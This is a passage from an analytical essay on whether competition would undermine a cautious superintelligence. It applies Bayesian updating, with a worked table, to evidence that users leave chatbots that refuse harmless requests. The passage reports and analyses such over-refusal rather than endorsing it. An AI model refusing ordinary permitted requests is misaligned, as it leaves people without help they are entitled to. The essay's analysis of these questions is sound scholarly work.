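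Differences in ability could matter even more. A conservative superintelligence that gave better answers than its rivals could keep its users, as the stricter proprietary models have. A clearly less capable one might lose them even if nobody minded its caution. The ease of switching chatbots therefore weakens today's evidence, but it could mean more or less pressure on a conservative superintelligence.

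### How much to update on today's evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much an observation should change someone's confidence in the objection. It multiplies the odds that the objection is true by the probability of the observation if the objection is true, divided by its probability if the objection is false.

Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%, and learns that users leave chatbots that often refuse harmless requests. Assume that this would happen with probability 0.95 if the objection is true and 0.85 if it is false. The two numbers are close because people have good reason to leave a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, whatever the prospects of a conservative superintelligence. The new probability is

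0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

An observation with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would be much more informative, even though it is less likely in both cases:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

The table shows the same two updates for people who start with other opinions.

| Starting probability | After learning that users leave over-refusing chatbots | After the more informative observation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 43% |
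| 50% | 53% | 75% |
| 80% | 82% | 92% |

Ten observations of the weaker kind would together raise a 50% prior to about 75%, as much as the single informative one, if they were independent. But complaints, abandoned chats and cancelled subscriptions may all result from the same faulty filter, and counting them separately would then exaggerate the case for the objection.

Under these assumptions, good evidence that users stay with chatbots that often refuse harmless requests should change someone's mind more than good evidence that they leave. If users stayed, the probabilities would be 0.05 and 0.15, and an even prior would fall to 25%.

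More informative evidence would have to come from agents that actually abstain in work with serious consequences. For example, several companies might sell equally capable agents at the same price for running factories or city services, with only some of the agents stopping to ask before a novel, irreversible step. This would be evidence that caution is uncompetitive only if customers left the agents that ask, stayed away even after permissive agents had caused expensive accidents, and kept leaving until developers stopped their agents from asking.

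A probability of 0.6 is reasonable if the objection is true, because the pressure might take longer to appear or might act through governments instead. If the objection is false, a lower probability of 0.2 is reasonable, because customers might misjudge the danger for a few years before changing their minds. Observers would also need to check who bore the losses from accidents, since customers abandoning the cautious agents would be stronger evidence if they bore those losses themselves than if other people did.
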